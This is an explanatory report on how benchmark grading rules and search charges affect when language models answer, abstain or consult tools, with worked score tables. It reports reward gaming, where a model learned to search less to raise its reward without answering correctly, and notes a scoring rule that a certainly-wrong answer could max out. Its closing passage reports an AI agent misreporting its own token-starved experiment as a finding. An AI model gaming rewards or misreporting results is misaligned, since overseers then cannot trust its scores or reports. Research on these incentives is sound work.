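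The versions trained to decide for themselves varied too much between training runs to show which training choices helped. Terven and colleagues point out that the penalty can influence a model only if the model already abstains some of the time. This kind of training compares several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the others' average. If the model answers every time, a higher threshold lowers all the scores by the same amount, so the model learns nothing from the comparison about when to abstain.

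Moon found a similar problem with new kinds of questions. A filter set up on TriviaQA and used at a threshold of 0.75 on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, did worse than never answering. Moon also trained one small model to apply thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but this rose to over 93% when Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words.

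### How the grading rule changes the ranking

AA-Omniscience is a current benchmark that penalises errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty for an error is 1 and the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. When the benchmark came out, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, while Grok 4 had the highest accuracy.

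Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and released a version of AA-Omniscience with 3,000 questions in October 2026. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists a different leading model for each of three measures.

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 at a lower effort setting, 67% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |
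| Hallucination rate (lowest is best) | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. We can use these figures to work out how the leaders would rank under other penalties. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and has a net score of 46, so it got 22% wrong and left about 10% without a full answer. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and left about 37% without a full answer.

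| Penalty | Threshold | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Never answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 68 | 59 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 46 | 54 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | 2 | 45 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −130 | 18 | 0 |

Claude Fable 5.1 comes first only if the penalty is below about 0.5 (a threshold of about 35%). At a penalty of 3, it scores barely higher than a model that never answers. These calculations assume that each model would give the same answers under every rule. If the questions stated a penalty of 9, Claude Fable 5.1 might decline many more of them, and its score could be much higher.

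The hallucination rate on its own is a poor guide, because a model can reduce it to zero by declining every question. On the benchmark's earlier version, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a small model with about a billion parameters, as having the lowest rate, 1%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the new version but isn't among the top three for net score, which implies that it answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

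Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* bases 10% of the company's overall ranking of models on accuracy and another 5% on 1 minus the hallucination rate. A model that never answers would score 5 of these 15 points, while one that answers everything and gets 40% right would score only 4.

With this combination, the confidence a model needs before answering also depends on how many questions it has got right. For a model that has made no errors so far, another answer raises the combined score only if its chance of being right is above 33% when the model has answered nothing yet, 50% when it has half the questions right, and 71% when it has 80% right. The threshold rises because each error makes up a larger share of the questions the model hasn't got right, so the best-informed models have to be the most cautious.

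## Language models that can look things up before answering

OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the SimpleQA questions correctly from memory. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report in *HalluHard* that with web search, a version of GPT-4o reached 90% and GPT-5 reached 95.1%. A model that can search the web, run code or reason at length before it answers is much like the forecaster who could buy coin flips. How well informed it is depends partly on what it gains by doing more of this work.

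### What a look-up costs a model

A search doesn't tire a model or cost it money, so a model has a reason to limit its searches only if the training or the test penalises them. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the developer deducts points for each search or each token (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), a search is worthwhile only when it raises the expected score by more than the deduction. If the score depends only on the final answer, training favours any search that raises the expected score, however slightly.

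A limit on length, time or the number of searches discourages less useful searches, as a price per search would. If a model may make only two searches for three questions, it should skip the search that would improve its answers least.

A model keeps the habits it learned in training, even though nothing is deducted from its reward afterward. *OpenThinkIMG* (2025) trained a model to use visual tools when answering questions about images. The model averaged about 0.63 tool calls per question at the start and only 0.10 to 0.12 after 250 to 300 training steps. The paper interprets the drop as learned efficiency, since the model kept the calls most likely to earn a reward. But the model has the same habit when a user has harder images and would gladly wait for more calls.

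### What each grading rule pays for a look-up

Let G(p) be the score a model expects when its best answer has a probability p of being right. A look-up that raises this probability from p₀ to p₁ gains G(p₁) − G(p₀). Under right-or-wrong marking G(p) = p. With a penalty of L for a wrong answer and no charge for abstaining,

G(p) = max(0, p − L(1 − p)).

The table gives the gain from three look-ups under five rules. Under the last two rules, the model states its confidence as well as its answer.

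| Grading rule | From 0.2 to 0.9 | From 0.2 to 0.7 | From 0.8 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Penalty of 3, free abstention | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Credit of 0.75 for abstaining | 0.15 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Quadratic score on confidence alone | 0.07 | −0.05 | 0.07 |
| Quadratic score plus a point for a right answer | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

With a penalty of 3, extra accuracy above the 75% confidence threshold adds four times as much to the model's expected score as it does under right-or-wrong marking, because a right answer scores 4 points more than a wrong one instead of 1. Extra accuracy below the threshold adds nothing, because the model should abstain there. If the model could make only two of the three look-ups, under right-or-wrong marking it should choose the two that start at 0.2, but under the penalty it should choose the two that end at 0.9. With a penalty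 of 9, none of the three would raise its expected score, because none takes its confidence above 90%.

The fourfold increase comes entirely from higher stakes. A credit of 0.75 for abstaining leads to the same decisions about when to answer, but scores then range only from 0 to 1, so the gains from searching are a quarter as large. If a search is worthwhile only when it raises the expected score by more than 0.12, a model that is 80% sure should search under the penalty but not under the credit.

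A penalty can also make worthwhile research look worthless at the start. Suppose one search raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.2 to 0.7, and a second raises it to 0.9. Under right-or-wrong marking, the first search raises the expected score by 0.5 and the second by 0.2. Under the penalty of 3, the first search adds nothing and the second adds 0.6. If each search costs 0.1, making both is well worth it, but a model that considers only the next search will abstain without searching.

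These figures assume that the model is equally confident after every look-up. Suppose instead that a search starting at a confidence of 0.2 settles the question 62.5% of the time and otherwise finds nothing. The model still gets 70% right on average if it always answers, but with a penalty of 3 the search is worth 0.625 instead of zero, because the model can answer when it has found the page and abstain when it hasn't.

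For the same reason, penalties for wrong answers reward a model for checking an answer it already has. Suppose a model is 80% sure of an answer, and a check has a 60% chance of confirming it and otherwise lowers the model's confidence to 50% without suggesting a better answer. Under right-or-wrong marking, the check adds nothing to the model's expected score, because the model gives the same answer either way. With the penalty of 3, the check adds 0.4, because the model can withhold the answer if its confidence falls.

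### Full marks for a wrong answer

If the quadratic score is applied only to a model's stated confidence, the model can get full marks by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0%, so searching cannot raise its score any further.

Even a model that gives its most likely answer with honest confidence can lower its expected score by searching. If its answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is 1 − p(1 − p), so a search that raises p from 0.2 to 0.7 lowers it from 0.84 to 0.79. The rule that information never lowers an honest forecaster's expected score applies to a fixed event, such as rain tomorrow. Here the event is "my answer is right", and the model changes the event when it changes its answer.

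The extra point for a right answer removes both problems. The model's expected score is then p² plus a constant, so every increase in p raises it, even when p is well below the point where a user would trust the answer. An increase from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.05, and one from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. A developer who wants a model to keep searching through a long series of inconclusive results has a reason to prefer this rule to a single penalty.

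### Charging for searches during training

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, compared models trained with and without a charge for tool calls. Their starting point was Search-R1, a method that trains a model to use a search engine and rewards it only for right answers. In one version of their own method, a right answer after m searches earns

cos(mπ / (2m + 4)),

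and a wrong answer earns nothing. A right answer is therefore worth 1 without a search, 0.87 after one search, 0.71 after two and 0.50 after four, the most they allowed.

Because the charge scales down the reward for a right answer, a first search is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of being right by more than about 15% of its previous value. An increase from 0.2 to 0.25 is enough, but one from 0.8 to 0.9 isn't. The charge mainly discourages searches on questions the model would probably get right without searching.

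Wang and colleagues also tried adding the reward for few searches to the reward for a right answer. A model that never searches and answers wrongly then gets a reward of 1, and a first search increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by at least 13 percentage points. On hard questions, many searches don't help that much. In training, the model learned to increase its reward by searching less, without getting the answer right.

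The experiments used models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained with two common algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The GRPO version compares the number of searches a model makes with the fewest that have so far led to a right answer to the same question, so the model isn't penalized for searching twice when a question needs two searches. The table shows the results on questions that people typed into a search engine.

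| Model and algorithm | Searches per question, no charge | With charge | Right answers, no charge | With charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, PPO | 1.74 | 1.01 | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| 3 billion, GRPO | 1.43 | 1.01 | 40.4% | 44.4% |
| 7 billion, PPO | 3.28 | 1.04 | 44.9% | 44.6% |
| 7 billion, GRPO | 1.70 | 0.99 | 39.9% | 44.4% |

With a penalty on searching, the larger model trained with PPO searched two thirds less and lost almost no accuracy. A version trained without search got 27% right, so nearly all the benefit of searching came from about one search per question. With the penalty, the smaller model's accuracy fell by almost five points under PPO but rose by four points under GRPO. Wang and colleagues also changed the instructions to tell the model to search only when necessary, so the penalty may not explain the whole fall in searches.

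The larger GRPO model learned to search more where it was less accurate. It searched 0.43 times per question on TriviaQA, where it got 60% right, and 1.22 times on MuSiQue, where questions require several facts and it got 13% right.

The evidence is thinner for models that can run code. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, Wang and colleagues' penalty for tool calls cut a small model's calls from 2.2 to 1.1 per problem, and its accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20%. A larger model made a third as many calls as before and kept its accuracy of 36.7%. *AdaTIR* (2026) adjusts the penalty to the problem's difficulty. In its comparison, which allowed one call per problem, Wang and colleagues' method reduced accuracy by as much as 14.2%, while *AdaTIR*'s method raised accuracy on the 2024 contest by 6.6 percentage points with 44.4% fewer calls. The comparison relies on a reconstruction of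 the earlier method, because Wang and colleagues had not published their code. The contest has only 30 problems, so a gain of 6.6 points is about two problems.

### Models that search and still get it wrong

Fan and colleagues tested what search adds when the questions are harder than SimpleQA's. Their benchmark, HalluHard, has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After each of the first two answers, another language model asks a follow-up question. Outside programming, the tested model must cite a source for its factual claims, and an automatic judge looks up each source to check that it exists and supports the claim. For programming, the judge looks for packages and functions that don't exist.

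The table gives the percentage of claims that failed the check or, for programming, the percentage of responses that contained an invention.

| Subject | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research papers | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
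| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode. But with search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law and Claude Opus 4.5 slightly worse on programming.

Search mostly eliminated invented sources. On research papers, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share that the cited source did not support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, so no grading rule would have helped them read those papers. Claude Opus 4.5 cited encyclopedias more often and GPT-5.2 found more research papers, which probably explains part of the difference between them.

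Longer reasoning had mixed effects. On the legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's error rate was 46.4% with reasoning off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's error rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting, though it cited 46% more sources at high effort than at low. Fan and colleagues observe that models that reason more tend to write longer, more detailed answers, which creates more opportunities for error.

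HalluHard mainly measures the share of a model's claims that are wrong, so a model could improve its score by making only safe claims. The judge checks up to five randomly chosen claims from each answer, which makes short and long answers easier to compare but does not reward a model for finding information that is hard to get.

In a separate test with short questions, reasoning also affected whether models answered. GPT-5.2 abstained much more often with reasoning, especially on obscure facts, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite pattern. Thinking longer can't supply a fact that a model never learned, but it may help the model detect that it lacks the fact. That is useful under a rule that penalises errors, but not under right-or-wrong marking.

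### Too little reason to look, or too little skill

A model that gives a wrong answer without searching may have had no incentive to search. It may also have been overconfident in its answer, or unable to use the search results it would have found. Better grading directly addresses only the lack of incentive.

To measure the effect of an incentive, researchers have to change the reward while keeping the model and its tools the same. Wang and colleagues come close to this, and they found that the price of a search strongly affects how often a model searches. Terven and colleagues changed the penalty for errors, but their model had no search results or documents to consult. It could respond to a higher penalty only by abstaining, so the results don't show whether penalties lead to more research. HalluHard varies the tools and the reasoning effort but keeps the grading the same, so it can show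 what search adds, but not how a model would use search if the penalty for errors were higher.

*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, 2026) isolates how well language models judge when they need a tool. The models' judgements of whether they needed one, and how much it would help, often differed from the measured need and benefit. Small estimators trained on the models' internal activity predicted both. Most of the open models tested did better when these estimators decided whether to call the tool than when the models decided themselves. Those models could already use the tool well enough to benefit from it, so part of their problem was deciding badly when to call it.

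When models do poorly at open-ended research, it is harder to tell from scores alone whether they lacked the skill to do better or had learned in training to stop too soon. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. In an earlier round, which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe in *We tried to automate Epoch*, the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. Models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out.

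Some agents fail despite plenty of effort. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. The agents ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. A larger reward for effort would probably not have closed that gap.

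AI models doing research can mistake a lack of resources for a lack of skill. In one test that Hong and colleagues describe, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.
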